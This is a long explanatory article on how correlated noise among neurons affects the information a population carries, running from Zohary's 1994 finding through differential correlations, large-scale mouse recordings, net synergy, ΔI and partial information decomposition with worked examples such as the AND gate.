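In 1994, Ehud Zohary and colleagues asked why monkeys did not perform much better on a visual discrimination task than the most sensitive MT neuron recorded. If the neurons' noise were independent, pooling many of them should have made the monkeys far better. As Kohn and colleagues recount, Zohary's team found that MT neurons with similar properties had correlated noise, which limits the benefit of averaging.

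The two-neuron calculation extends to *N* identically tuned neurons. Switching the stimulus changes their summed response by *N*. The variance of the sum has *N* terms for the neurons' own noise and *N*(*N*−1) terms of size ρ for the noise that pairs share. Dividing the squared change by the variance gives

$$d'^2 = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

As *N* grows, the equivalent number of independent neurons approaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, ten neurons are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2 and a thousand to 9.9. Adding more neurons would never bring the total above ten.

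Real neurons are not identical, and small differences can change the result greatly. If half of the thousand neurons prefer A and half prefer B, with the correlation still 0.1 between every pair, a decoder that subtracts one group from the other cancels the shared noise, and the squared discriminability rises from 9.9 to 1,111. It also rises without opposite preferences. If all the neurons prefer B, but half change their average response by 1.5 and half by only 0.5, the best decoder reaches 288. It mostly subtracts the weakly tuned neurons from the strongly tuned ones, which removes the shared noise and leaves a good part of the signal.

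In *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014) found even larger effects in models. Positive correlations could reduce the probability of confusing two stimuli by many orders of magnitude in populations of a few tens of neurons, and diversity like that of real neurons increased the benefit.

Diversity helps against only some patterns of correlation. Suppose neurons are correlated only with others that have the same preference, A or B. Subtracting one group's activity from the other's no longer cancels the shared noise, and the thousand neurons reach only 19.6. Many studies have found a similar pattern in the cortex, where noise correlations tend to be strongest between neurons with similar tuning. This pattern caps the information a population can carry when its neurons' tuning curves differ only in their preferred stimulus. If the curves also vary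 in shape, the cap can disappear.

### Noise that looks like a stimulus

So whether information levels off depends on the kind of noise correlation, not its size. In *Information-limiting correlations*, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014) concluded that the only correlations that impose a ceiling are those produced by fluctuations that look exactly like a change in the stimulus. They called these *differential correlations*.

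Suppose an animal is looking at a grating tilted at 45°, and on one trial every neuron in its visual cortex responds as it normally would to 45.5°. No decoder could detect the error from the population's activity, however many neurons it used, because a 45.5° grating would normally produce the same activity.

The mathematics uses *linear Fisher information*, the counterpart of squared discriminability for a variable that changes continuously:

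$$I = \mathbf{f}'^{\,T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbf{f}'$$

The vector **f**′ lists how much each neuron's average response changes per degree, and the matrix Σ contains the variances and covariances of the noise. The inverse, 1/*I*, is the smallest variance that an unbiased linear decoder's estimate can have. Now add stimulus-like noise with variance ε to a population that would otherwise carry information *I*₀. The covariance between two neurons increases by ε times the product of their entries in **f**′, and the information becomes

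$$I = \frac{I_0}{1+\varepsilon I_0}$$

If *I*₀ keeps growing as neurons are added, *I* approaches 1/ε. The ceiling for identical neurons is a special case in which ε = ρ. These neurons all respond to the stimulus in the same way, so any fluctuation they all share looks like a stimulus change.

Even tiny differential correlations can matter. If the stimulus-like error has a standard deviation of 0.5°, its variance ε is 0.25, and no decoder's estimate can have a standard deviation below 0.5°. For two neurons whose average responses each change by a tenth of a standard deviation per degree, this error adds only 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0025 to their noise correlation, well below the typical values of 0.01 to 0.2. Moreno-Bote and colleagues warned that larger, harmless correlations would probably hide such small ones. They also found that lowering correlations in general does not necessarily increase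 information.

We have good reason to expect some noise of this kind. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that the cortex receives its input from a smaller population of neurons and must inherit any noise in that input. If photoreceptors in the eye respond as if the grating were tilted a little further, adding neurons in the cortex cannot correct the error.

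The original proof covered only particular patterns of noise. Moosavi and colleagues extended it to any sequence of growing samples from one fixed population. If information keeps rising towards a ceiling as the sample grows, differential correlations must be present. An experimenter can therefore detect these tiny correlations by looking for a ceiling, without measuring them directly.

### Shuffling trials

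To find out how noise correlations affect information in real recordings, researchers compare the data with a version without those correlations. They create it by shuffling each neuron's responses separately across trials with the same stimulus. An artificial trial might combine the first neuron's response from trial 3 with the second neuron's response from trial 17. Each neuron keeps the same average response and variability, but the neurons no longer fluctuate together. A decoder's performance on the shuffled trials shows how much information the same neurons would carry if their noise were independent.

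Shuffling works only if the experimenter can repeat a stimulus many times, and even then some correlations appear by chance. Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, had 217 to 332 usable trials per stimulus. After shuffling, the variance of the correlations across pairs of neurons was still about half as large as in the real data, so the correlation measured for any single pair is unreliable. Shuffling also cannot remove the influence neurons have already had on one another's firing, because that influence is part of each neuron's own responses.

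### Does information level off in large populations?

Rumyantsev and colleagues recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons at once in each of five mice, mostly in the primary visual cortex (V1), while the mice watched gratings tilted 30° left or right of vertical. Squared discriminability rose linearly with the number of neurons in the shuffled data, but levelled off at around 1,000 neurons in the real data.

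The largest direction of noise was about ten times stronger than any other, but it did almost no harm because it was nearly perpendicular to the signal. The ceiling came mainly from the third-largest direction, which lined up with the signal. A decoder that ignored noise correlations did almost as well as the best linear decoder, which makes sense if the harmful noise looks like signal and no decoder can remove it.

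Smaller recordings gave similar evidence. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* (2021), Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues recorded 273 to 386 neurons in mouse V1 while the animals watched moving gratings. Each added neuron contributed less information than the one before, whereas in shuffled data information grew linearly. They did not reach the ceiling, but they extrapolated from a fitted curve that tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in mouse V1, would carry 95% of the available information about direction.

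A similar result holds for position in the hippocampus. In *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity limit the accuracy of hippocampal spatial representations*, Hazon, Minces and colleagues (2022) recorded 151 to 497 neurons per session in 12 mice running along a 120 cm track. The median decoding error was 9.4 cm, about the length of a mouse, and shuffling the data to remove noise correlations cut it to 5.2 cm. In line with the theory, mice whose place fields had more varied slopes lost less accuracy to noise correlations. The team estimated that accuracy levels off between about 300 and 1,400 neurons, but half of the sessions had 235 neurons or fewer, so this estimate depends heavily on the curve they fitted.

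The largest recordings gave a different result. In *High precision coding in visual cortex* (2021), Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex. They could decode orientation differences as small as 0.35°, almost 100 times finer than mice detect in behavioural experiments, and the error did not level off as they added neurons. Team member Marius Pachitariu suggested in a news article from Janelia, their research campus, that the earlier studies had recorded too few neurons.

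Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed recordings from that project, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. They measured the noise in each direction of the state space and how closely each direction aligned with the signal. The noisiest directions overlapped with the signal, which made the neurons redundant, but too much of the signal lay along less noisy directions for information to reach a ceiling. For one mouse, information should grow roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons would carry about 3.3 times as much information. All five mice showed the same pattern.

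They also tested the 2020 method, which keeps only a few directions of the state space, on simulated neurons whose information had no ceiling, and it still produced a plateau. They showed too that a levelling-off curve can fit the data well over a limited range without establishing a ceiling, because information could grow more and more slowly even without stimulus-like noise. But the 2020 team had also found a plateau with decoders that did not rely on the same reduction, so the dispute isn't entirely settled.

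The finding that noise correlations reduce information is fairly secure, since shuffling improves decoding within the range that experimenters recorded. The evidence for a ceiling near 1,000 neurons in V1 now looks weak. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge that information cannot literally grow "without bound", because the cortex cannot contain more information about the stimulus than the retina supplies. If they are right, any ceiling probably lies well beyond 20,000 neurons, at least for mice passively watching gratings within a few degrees of each other.

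### When correlated noise improves behaviour

An animal can use only the information that later brain areas extract. If mouse V1 represents orientation almost 100 times more finely than mice can report it, most of that precision does not affect their behaviour. A code that carries less information but is easier for those later areas to read might then be more useful to the animal.

Correlated activity may be easier to read because many neurons combine inputs over only about 5 to 10 milliseconds, so they are more likely to fire when several input spikes arrive together. A neuron's branches can also have a disproportionately strong response to inputs that arrive close together in space and time.

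Suppose each of the two neurons that prefer B indicates B when its response is above the midpoint between its two averages, and A when it is below. With independent noise, the neurons agree on 57% of trials. With a correlation of 0.5 they agree on 71%, but they are also wrong together more often. The correlation lowers the best decoder's accuracy from 76% to 72%, while a cruder decoder that follows the neurons when they agree and guesses when they disagree is right 69% of the time in both cases. If the animal responds only when the neurons agree, the correlation raises the share of trials with a correct response from 48% to 55%, but it also leads to more errors.

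In an experiment on the mouse posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in decisions and navigation, mice ran through a virtual maze and chose a direction according to the location of a sound or, in another task, visual cues that they had to add up along the way. Shuffling the trials to remove the correlations made the stimulus easier to decode, so the correlations were reducing the information. Yet correlations were higher when the mice chose correctly, the opposite of what would be expected if accuracy simply followed the amount of information.

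The experimenters then modelled the choices trial by trial. In the visual task they checked whether separate groups of neurons indicated the same stimulus, and in the sound task they checked whether activity at different moments did. When the signals agreed, the information in the population affected the choice more strongly. According to the fitted model, the mice performed better with the correlations than they would have without them, even though the correlations reduced the information.

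This benefit is an estimate, because nobody removed the correlations while the mice were performing the task. The mice may also have been more engaged on correct trials, which could have raised both their accuracy and the correlations. Stimulation experiments come closer to a causal test. When experimenters used light to trigger spikes in mice's brains, the mice detected the stimulation better if the spikes were more synchronous, even at the same firing rate. This supports the proposed mechanism, although detecting an artificial burst of activity is much simpler than choosing a path through a maze.

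The results from monkeys are mixed. Koren, Lochmann and colleagues (2016), in *Noise correlations in V4 area correlate with behavioral performance in visual discrimination task*, also found that correlations were higher when the monkeys responded correctly. But other experiments on attention and learning in monkey visual cortex linked better performance to lower correlations. Nogueira, Peltier and colleagues, in *Identifying the most influential features of neural population responses for information encoding and behavior*, found that changes in the average correlation had negligible or inconsistent effects on both information and performance. The average may be the wrong thing to measure. In the thousand-neuron examples, the same correlation of 0.1 between every pair gave a squared discriminability of 9.9 or 1,111, depending on how the neurons were tuned.

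## How did neuroscientists first measure synergy, and what does the number mean?

Squared discriminability applies to only two stimuli at a time. To compare a pair of neurons with its members over a whole set of stimuli, neuroscientists use *net synergy*, the information that two responses carry together minus the sum of what each carries alone:

$$\text{net synergy} = I(S;R_1,R_2) - I(S;R_1) - I(S;R_2)$$

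Here *S* is the stimulus, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two neurons' responses. A positive value means that the two neurons together carry more information about the stimulus than the sum of what each carries alone, and a negative value means net redundancy. For the earlier pair of neurons, each correct on 90% of trials, net synergy is 0.74 − 1.06 = −0.32 bits.

Timothy Gawne and Barry Richmond made an early comparison of this kind in 1993. They recorded 28 pairs of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, each pair through a single electrode, so the two cells were close together. Such cells could carry the same information, separate information, or more information together than the sum of what each carried alone. On average, about 20% of the information was redundant, and they found no sign of synergy. The cells' responses were much less alike than their closeness would suggest. One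 neuron's average responses to the stimuli accounted for only about 19% of the variation in the other's, and its trial-to-trial noise accounted for less than 6% of the variation in the other's noise.

Gawne and Richmond argued that even this much redundancy is a severe limit, because a pool of neurons with 20% redundancy in every pair could carry at most five times as much information as one neuron. This limit follows if each added neuron contributes 80% as much new information as the one before (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5). But measurements on pairs do not determine how redundancy builds up in a larger group. Suppose each neuron carries five bits, one shared by all the neurons and four of its own. Any two neurons then share 20% of the information each carries, but a hundred neurons carry 401 bits, about eighty times as much as one.

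### Pairs of spikes in a fly

Synergy can occur between spikes of a single neuron as well as between neurons. *Synergy in a Neural Code* (Brenner, Strong and colleagues, 2000) measured it in H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly's visual system. The fly watched a pattern of vertical bars that jumped to a new position every two milliseconds, and the same ten-second sequence of jumps was shown 360 times.

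The team wanted to measure information without deciding beforehand what a spike stands for. They chose a kind of event, such as a single spike or two spikes 3 milliseconds apart, and counted how often it occurred at each moment of the sequence. If the event's rate at time *t* is *r*(*t*) and its average rate over the whole sequence of length *T* is *r̄*, each event carries on average

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \frac{r(t)}{\bar r}\,\log_2\frac{r(t)}{\bar r}\,dt$$

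An event carries no information about the stimulus if it is equally likely at every moment, and two bits if it occurs at a steady rate during one particular quarter of the sequence and at no other time.

A single spike carried 1.53 bits. The neuron averaged 37 spikes per second, so if each spike had contributed independently, the total would have been about 56 bits per second. The whole spike train carried 75. Much of the difference came from spikes in quick succession. The closest pairs carried up to 130% more information than two separate spikes. Pairs somewhat further apart were 10 to 20% redundant, and beyond 30 to 40 milliseconds the spikes contributed independently.

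Close pairs were informative partly because they were rare, but a rare event is useful only if the stimulus reliably triggers it, as it did here. When the stimulus was repeated, the two spikes in a close pair shifted together "as if connected by a stiff spring", so the interval between them varied much less than the arrival time of either. Brenner and colleagues compare such pairs to "sh" in written English, whose sound is not a combination of the sounds of "s" and "h".

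A fly reacts to a change in motion within about 30 to 40 milliseconds. In that time, the extra information adds up to about 0.8 bits, enough to distinguish almost twice as many patterns of motion if later cells are sensitive to the intervals between spikes. Brenner and colleagues point out that synapses do respond to intervals of 2 to 20 milliseconds. They also stress that the amounts are specific to this neuron and these stimuli, although the method applies equally to spikes from two cells.

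### A second form of the same number

Brenner and colleagues also used *conditional* mutual information to rewrite net synergy in a form that shows where it comes from. This quantity, *I*(*R*₁;*R*₂|*S*), is the information one neuron's response gives about the other's when the stimulus is already known, averaged over stimuli.

Start with the information that *R*₂ gives about the stimulus and *R*₁ taken together. One can count what it gives about the stimulus first and then what it adds about *R*₁, or the other way round. The total is the same:

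$$I(S;R_2) + I(R_1;R_2\mid S) = I(R_1;R_2) + I(S;R_2\mid R_1)$$

The joint information about the stimulus is what *R*₁ provides plus what *R*₂ adds once *R*₁ is known, or *I*(*S*;*R*₁) + *I*(*S*;*R*₂|*R*₁). Putting this into the definition of net synergy leaves *I*(*S*;*R*₂|*R*₁) − *I*(*S*;*R*₂), and by the equation above,

$$\text{net synergy} = I(R_1;R_2\mid S) - I(R_1;R_2)$$

Net synergy is the dependence between the neurons' responses at a fixed stimulus minus their overall dependence. The dependence at a fixed stimulus is noise correlation in a broad sense that includes every statistical relation between the responses, not only a tendency to rise and fall together. The overall dependence also includes similarity that arises because both neurons respond to the same stimuli.

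Two extreme cases show how the forms agree. In the first, the stimulus is one fair bit and both neurons copy it. In the second, each neuron fires or stays silent at random, and the stimulus is the exclusive-or of the two responses, so it is "on" when exactly one neuron fires. All amounts are in bits:

| Case | First neuron alone | Second neuron alone | Both | Dependence at fixed stimulus | Overall dependence | Net synergy |
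|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

When the two neurons are copies, the second adds no information about the stimulus. Each response perfectly predicts the other, but only because both follow the stimulus, so once the stimulus is known, one response gives no further information about the other. In the exclusive-or case, neither response helps predict the other until the stimulus is known, and then each determines the other. The earlier pair, which fired in unison for stimulus A and oppositely for B, has this code.

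Neither kind of dependence can be negative, so net synergy cannot exceed the dependence at a fixed stimulus. A pair without noise correlations therefore cannot have positive net synergy. In older experiments that recorded two neurons on different days, experimenters had to assume that the neurons' noise was independent, so they could find only net redundancy or zero net synergy.

### Three kinds of independence

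In 2003 Elad Schneidman, William Bialek and Michael Berry brought these quantities together in one framework. They distinguished three senses in which two neurons can be independent, each with its own measure:

| Kind of independence | What it means | Measure that equals zero |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Overall, one response does not predict the other | *I*(*R*₁;*R*₂) |
| Conditional | With the stimulus held fixed, one response does not predict the other | Average over stimuli of the information between the responses |
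| Information | The pair carries exactly the sum of what its members carry | Net synergy |

Suppose stimuli A and B are equally common, and two neurons each fire on half of the trials with A and never fire for B. If their noise is independent, they have conditional independence. They lack activity independence, because when one is silent the stimulus is more likely to be B, so the other is more likely to be silent too. The net synergy is −0.07 bits.

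The exclusive-or pair has activity independence without conditional independence. Its activity independence depends on how often each stimulus appears, as well as on the neurons. If A became more common than B, the two cells would agree more often than they disagreed, and the activity of one could be used to help predict the activity of the other.

Information independence can also occur without either of the others. Suppose a light appears on the left or right while a tone is high or low, with all four combinations equally likely. In the first half of each trial, both neurons fire if the light is on the left and stay silent if it is on the right. In the second half, each neuron fires at random, but the two match if the tone is high and differ if it is low. Each neuron alone carries one bit, about the light. Together they carry two bits, about the light and the tone, so net synergy is zero.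 This is because the redundancy from the copied light bit cancels the synergy from the exclusive-or tone bit. Later measures are meant to quantify the two separately.

Any two kinds of independence imply the third, because net synergy is the difference between the other two measures. Net synergy alone is therefore an incomplete description, and Schneidman, Bialek and Berry recommended reporting at least two of the three measures. Net synergy is also an average over stimuli, so a pair that is synergistic for some stimuli and redundant for others can have a net synergy of zero.

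### Can a decoder ignore the correlations?

In a 2001 study of the retina, Sheila Nirenberg, Peter Latham and colleagues asked whether decoding neurons' responses requires knowledge of their noise correlations. Their reason was partly practical. To describe how ten neurons respond together in ten short time bins, with at most one spike per neuron per bin, an experimenter needs the probabilities of about 10³⁰ patterns. If decoding does not require knowledge of the correlations, measurements of single neurons are enough.

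Suppose a decoder uses the correct response probabilities for each neuron but multiplies them as if the noise were independent:

$$P_{\text{ind}}(r_1,r_2\mid s) = P(r_1\mid s)\,P(r_2\mid s)$$

Bayes' rule converts these into a probability for each stimulus given the responses, *P*ind(*s*|*r*₁,*r*₂). The decoder is then applied to the real, correlated responses. If it gives every stimulus the same probability as a decoder that accounts for the correlations, it can safely ignore them.

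Shuffling trials is a different test because it changes the responses themselves. The *shuffled-information difference* is the information in the real responses minus the information in the shuffled ones.

In 2005 Latham and Nirenberg used small constructed distributions to show how far these measures can diverge. In one, there are three equally likely stimuli, and each neuron fires one, two or three spikes. The two neurons never fire the same number:

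| Stimulus | Spike counts that occur, half the time each | Extra combinations if the noise were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 3, 3 and 2 | 2 and 2, 3 and 3 |
| B | 1 and 3, 3 and 1 | 1 and 1, 3 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 2, 2 and 1 | 1 and 1, 2 and 2 |

One neuron alone rules out one stimulus. For example, if it fires twice, the stimulus is A or C. This provides log₂3 − log₂2, or 0.585 bits. Both neurons together always identify the stimulus, which provides log₂3, or 1.585 bits. Net synergy is therefore 1.585 − 2 × 0.585 = 0.415 bits. Shuffling makes the two neurons' counts equal on half of all trials, and equal counts leave two stimuli possible. The shuffled responses therefore carry 1.085 bits, so the shuffled-information difference is 1.585 − 1.085 = 0.5 bits.

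A decoder that assumes independence can still identify the stimulus from every real response, even though both results suggest that the correlations matter. Suppose the first neuron fires twice and the second three times. The decoder rules out B, because the first neuron never fires twice for B, and C, because the second never fires three times for C. That leaves A, which is correct. The other five combinations work the same way. Only equal counts would be ambiguous, and they never occur.

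Schneidman, Bialek and Berry had already published an example with the same net synergy, also with three stimuli and three possible responses, and drawn the opposite conclusion. They argued that a measure that equals zero in such a case has missed an important correlation. Both sides describe the code correctly. The correlations make the code unambiguous by preventing equal counts, but the decoder doesn't have to take them into account to benefit.

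Net synergy can also be zero when correlations matter, as in the light-and-tone example. A decoder that assumes independence cannot identify the tone there, because each neuron's firing in the second half of the trial is random by itself. The shuffled-information difference can likewise be zero when correlations matter, because shuffling may add information in one part of a code and remove it in another.

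*Role of correlations in population coding* (Latham and Roudi, 2011) explains when a decoder can ignore correlations. If several stimuli could have produced the same response, a model that treats neurons as independent has to preserve the relative probabilities of that response under those stimuli. It may be badly wrong about everything else. Latham and Roudi credit *Correlation and independence in the neural code* with a general mathematical statement of the condition.

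### A loss larger than the information

To measure how much a decoder suffers when it cannot ignore the correlations, Nirenberg, Latham and colleagues proposed a quantity they called ΔI:

$$\Delta I = \sum_{r} P(r)\sum_s P(s\mid r)\,\log_2\frac{P(s\mid r)}{P_{\text{ind}}(s\mid r)}$$

Here *r* stands for the responses of all the neurons. ΔI is zero only if the two decoders agree about every response that occurs, and positive otherwise.

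Latham and Roudi interpret ΔI as the average number of yes-or-no questions wasted by someone who guesses the stimulus from the responses without knowing about the correlations. For example, to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, the best first question splits the range in half, and ten questions are enough. If the number is always 512 or below, a player who doesn't know this wastes one question.

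Schneidman, Bialek and Berry objected that ΔI is not an amount of lost information, because it can exceed the information present. For example, four neurons might each indicate correctly whether a stimulus is on the left or right on 90% of trials, and always make the same errors. Together they carry only as much information as one of them, 0.53 bits. A decoder that assumes independence counts the same evidence four times, so when the neurons indicate "left", it gives the left a probability of 99.98% instead of 90%. ΔI is then 0.80 bits, more than the neurons carry. In terms of questions, using this decoder is worse than ignoring the neurons. Yet it still picks the correct side on 90% of trials, as often as the best possible decoder.

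They also objected that ΔI does not distinguish helpful correlations from harmful ones. The earlier example of two neurons that each fire on half of the trials with A and never with B shows the problem. If exactly one of them fires on each A trial, the pair identifies the stimulus perfectly and net synergy is +0.38 bits. If they always fire or stay silent together, the second neuron adds no information and net synergy is −0.31 bits. Yet ΔI is nearly the same share of the joint information in both cases, about 16% in the first and 17% in the second.

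Latham and Nirenberg replied in 2005 by proving that ΔI is an upper bound on the information lost. Their proof treats sequences of *n* stimuli as messages that a decoder has to identify from the responses. A decoder using the correct probabilities can distinguish up to about 2^(*nI*) messages before errors become common, where *I* is the mutual information. With the wrong probabilities, the limit is about 2^(*nI*\*), where *I*\* is at most *I*, so the loss is *I* − *I*\*. For example, if one decoder can separate orientations 1° apart and another needs them to be 2° apart, the second distinguishes half as many orientations and so loses one bit.

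To calculate the loss, they considered decoders that raise *P*ind(*r*|*s*) to a power θ before applying Bayes' rule, and found the θ that requires the fewest extra questions. With θ = 1, this is the original decoder, which requires ΔI extra questions. With θ = 0, the decoder ignores the responses, and the number of extra questions equals all of the information, *I*. The loss is the minimum over all θ, so it cannot exceed ΔI or *I*. In the four-neuron example, θ = ¼ exactly undoes the fourfold counting, and the loss is zero.

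Latham and Roudi concede that ΔI is "not a true information loss" but argue that small values are meaningful because the real loss can be no larger than ΔI. This is a fair defence of small values, but a large ΔI is compatible with either a large loss or none. They report that ΔI was around 10% of the total information in most of the experiments they reviewed. In the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, it was small for pairs and triplets but rose to about 40% for groups of eight.

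Even the refined loss may be too high. Eyherabide (2016), in *Disambiguating the Role of Noise Correlations When Decoding Neural Populations Together*, describes two neurons that both fire once or both fire twice when a square appears. For a circle, one fires twice and the other three times. For a decoder that assumes the neurons fire independently given the shape, two spikes from each are equally likely with either shape. If squares are more common, the decoder chooses the square, which is always correct. With squares on 60% of trials and each response equally likely for its shape, the refined measure still gives a loss of 0.22 bits out of 0.97. A decoder that never errs on single stimuli never errs on a sequence of them either, so Eyherabide concludes that the measure is flawed. If circles were more common, however, the same decoder would always mistake two spikes from each neuron for a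 circle.

He then added a third neuron that responded only to an unrelated letter. The refined loss for all three neurons together could be much larger than the sum of the losses for the two groups. It approached 100% of the transmitted information in the extreme case where nearly every trial has the same shape and letter, so there is hardly any information to lose. Even so, adding a neuron that has nothing to do with the correlations should not increase a measure of how much they matter.

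### Encoding and decoding

Each measure is sound as an answer to its own question. Net synergy and the shuffled-information difference are about encoding, or what the responses contain. Net synergy compares the pair with the sum of its members, and the shuffled-information difference compares the pair with the same neurons if their noise were independent. ΔI is about decoding: it limits how much a decoder can lose by treating the noise as independent. The constructed pairs show how little one measure constrains another:

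| Pair | Net synergy (bits) | Shuffled-information difference (bits) | ΔI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Light and tone | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Spike counts never equal | +0.42 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Exactly one neuron fires for A | +0.38 | +0.45 | 0.16 |
| Both or neither fire for A | −0.31 | −0.24 | 0.05 |

Encoding is simpler to study than decoding, because the information in a set of responses does not depend on the decoder. Schneidman, Bialek and Berry argued that no measure of decoding can be equally general. A decoder that always mistakes A for B and B for A preserves all the information about the stimulus but is wrong on every trial. How bad an error is also depends on what the animal is doing. A monkey that misjudges the position of a branch may die if it is jumping to it, but not if it is reaching for fruit.

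Latham and Roudi accept a related limit on ΔI, which assumes a decoder that makes the best use of its probabilities. In their example, a linear decoder has to sort eight stimuli into two classes. ΔI is zero, but a boundary placed as if the noise were independent misclassifies about a quarter of the responses in one class, while a boundary placed with knowledge of the correlations produces no errors. In other cases, ΔI is positive even though the best linear boundary is the same with or without that knowledge. For a brain area that can only add up weighted inputs, the relevant test is to compare the boundaries placed with and without knowledge of the correlations.

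Net synergy is still in use. *MINT*, a software toolbox for analysing neural recordings, calculates it under the name "redundancy-synergy index". It also calculates shuffled information and separate estimates of synergy and redundancy.

None of these measures describes how a brain learns to read its own neurons. A downstream cell learns from correlated activity from the start. It never receives shuffled responses, and it has no single-neuron probabilities to multiply together. Latham and Roudi therefore think the more important question is how correlations affect learning, and in 2011 they knew of no general answer.

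## How can synergy and redundancy be separated when both are present?

The earlier light-and-tone pair has a net synergy of zero because one redundant bit and one synergistic bit cancel. The target consists of two independent fair bits, the light A and the tone B. One unit holds A and a random bit C, and the other holds A and the exclusive-or of B and C.

Net synergy is also zero for two units that share no information and each hold a different bit. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses a version of the cancelling pair with a third target bit that only one source holds. Its net synergy is still zero, although the pair has one redundant, one unique and one synergistic bit.

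Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed the *partial information decomposition* (PID), which reports synergy and redundancy separately. It splits the information that several *sources*, such as neurons, carry about a *target*, such as a stimulus. With two sources there are four parts: the redundant information that each source carries by itself, the unique information in the first source, the unique information in the second, and the synergistic information.

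### Three equations and four unknowns

Call the target *T* and the sources *X*₁ and *X*₂. The four parts have to satisfy three equations:

$$I(T;X_1,X_2)=\text{Red}+\text{Unq}_1+\text{Unq}_2+\text{Syn}$$

$$I(T;X_1)=\text{Red}+\text{Unq}_1$$

$$I(T;X_2)=\text{Red}+\text{Unq}_2$$

Subtracting the second and third equations from the first shows that net synergy equals synergy minus redundancy. An experimenter can estimate the left-hand sides, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. For the cancelling pair, the left-hand sides are 2, 1 and 1 bits. One solution has one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information. Another has no redundancy, no synergy and one unique bit in each unit. Any redundancy between zero and one bit also gives a solution. The equations therefore do not establish that both units hold A.

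Separating them therefore requires a definition of one of the four parts, which then determines the other three. If no part can be negative, redundancy cannot exceed the information carried by the less informative source. That still leaves a range of possible values, and researchers have proposed many definitions that give different values within it.

### Three definitions of redundancy

Williams and Beer start from the observation that two sources can be equally informative on average but about different outcomes of the target. They first measure how much a source contributes when the target has one particular value *t*, which they call *specific information*:

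$$I(T{=}t;X)=\sum_x P(x|t)\,\log_2\frac{P(t|x)}{P(t)}$$

For each value they take the smaller of the two sources' contributions, and then they average over values:

$$I_{\min}=\sum_t P(t)\,\min_i I(T{=}t;X_i)$$

*Minimum mutual information* (MMI) is simpler. It averages before taking the minimum, so redundancy is the smaller of *I*(*T*;*X*₁) and *I*(*T*;*X*₂). As a result, the source with less information about *T* never has any unique information.

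Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, define unique information first. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains this with a character, Alice, who sees only one source and has to prove that it contains something the other lacks. She can do so if there is a game, with rewards that depend on her action and the target, in which she would win more on average than a player who sees only the other source. Whether such a game exists depends only on how each source relates to the target, not on how the sources relate to each other, because neither player sees both.

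Bertschinger and colleagues therefore consider every joint distribution *Q* that preserves the relation between each source and the target but may change the relation between the sources. They define

$$\text{Unq}_1=\min_{Q}\,I_Q(T;X_1\mid X_2)$$

The quantity on the right is the information the first source adds once the second is known. It includes both unique and synergistic information, and the minimisation removes as much of the synergy as possible. Synergy is then the actual joint information minus the smallest joint information that any such *Q* allows. Griffith and Koch independently arrived at an equivalent measure.

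### The AND gate

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent fair bits, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, and its entropy is 0.811 bits. The two inputs determine the output, so together they provide all 0.811 bits of information about it. If one input is 0, the output must be 0, but if that input is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing one input therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so each input alone provides 0.311 bits.

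MMI gives a redundancy of 0.311 bits directly, and I_min gives the same value after averaging over the two outputs. When the output is 1, each input is also 1, which raises the probability of that output from ¼ to ½ and so contributes one bit. When the output is 0, an input contributes only 0.082 bits on average, because a third of the time it is 1 and lowers the probability of that output. Weighting these contributions by the probability of each output gives (¼ × 1) + (¾ × 0.082) = 0.311 bits.

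To calculate Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, we can replace the independent inputs with two that are always equal. Both are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. The output is always 0 when they are 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when they are 1. Each input still has the same relation to the output as before, but the second now adds nothing to the first. Unique information is therefore zero, and the smallest possible joint information is 0.311 bits. Synergy is the original joint information minus this minimum, or 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

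All three definitions give 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy, whereas net synergy is only 0.189 bits. The half bit of synergy can be interpreted through the cases where the first input is 1, which happens half of the time, because the second input then determines the output.

The redundancy is more surprising, because the inputs are independent. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, argue that the inputs can still share information about the output, since when both are 0, either one is enough to deduce that the output is 0. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) reports that others argued for zero redundancy, and that researchers agreed only that the answer lay between 0 and 0.311 bits. The same paper rejects using ΔI, the information lost by decoding as if noise were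 independent, to measure synergy. For the AND gate, ΔI is 0.104 bits, which would make the redundancy −0.085 bits.

"Synergy" here covers more than codes like exclusive-or. For the earlier pair of neurons, which are each correct on 90% of trials and have independent noise, all three definitions give 0.53 bits of redundancy and 0.21 bits of synergy, even though the best decoder only checks whether the neurons agree. Agreement counts as synergistic because it adds certainty that neither neuron provides alone. Positive synergy is therefore not evidence that the units jointly represent something they don't also represent separately.

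### Where the definitions disagree

When the target is a copy of two independent fair bits and each source holds one of them, each source intuitively has one unique bit. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives this result. The target fixes both sources, so only the actual joint distribution preserves each source's relation to the target, and the minimum is the actual value. I_min instead gives one redundant bit, no unique information and one synergistic bit, because each source provides one bit about each of the target's four values. MMI gives the same decomposition.

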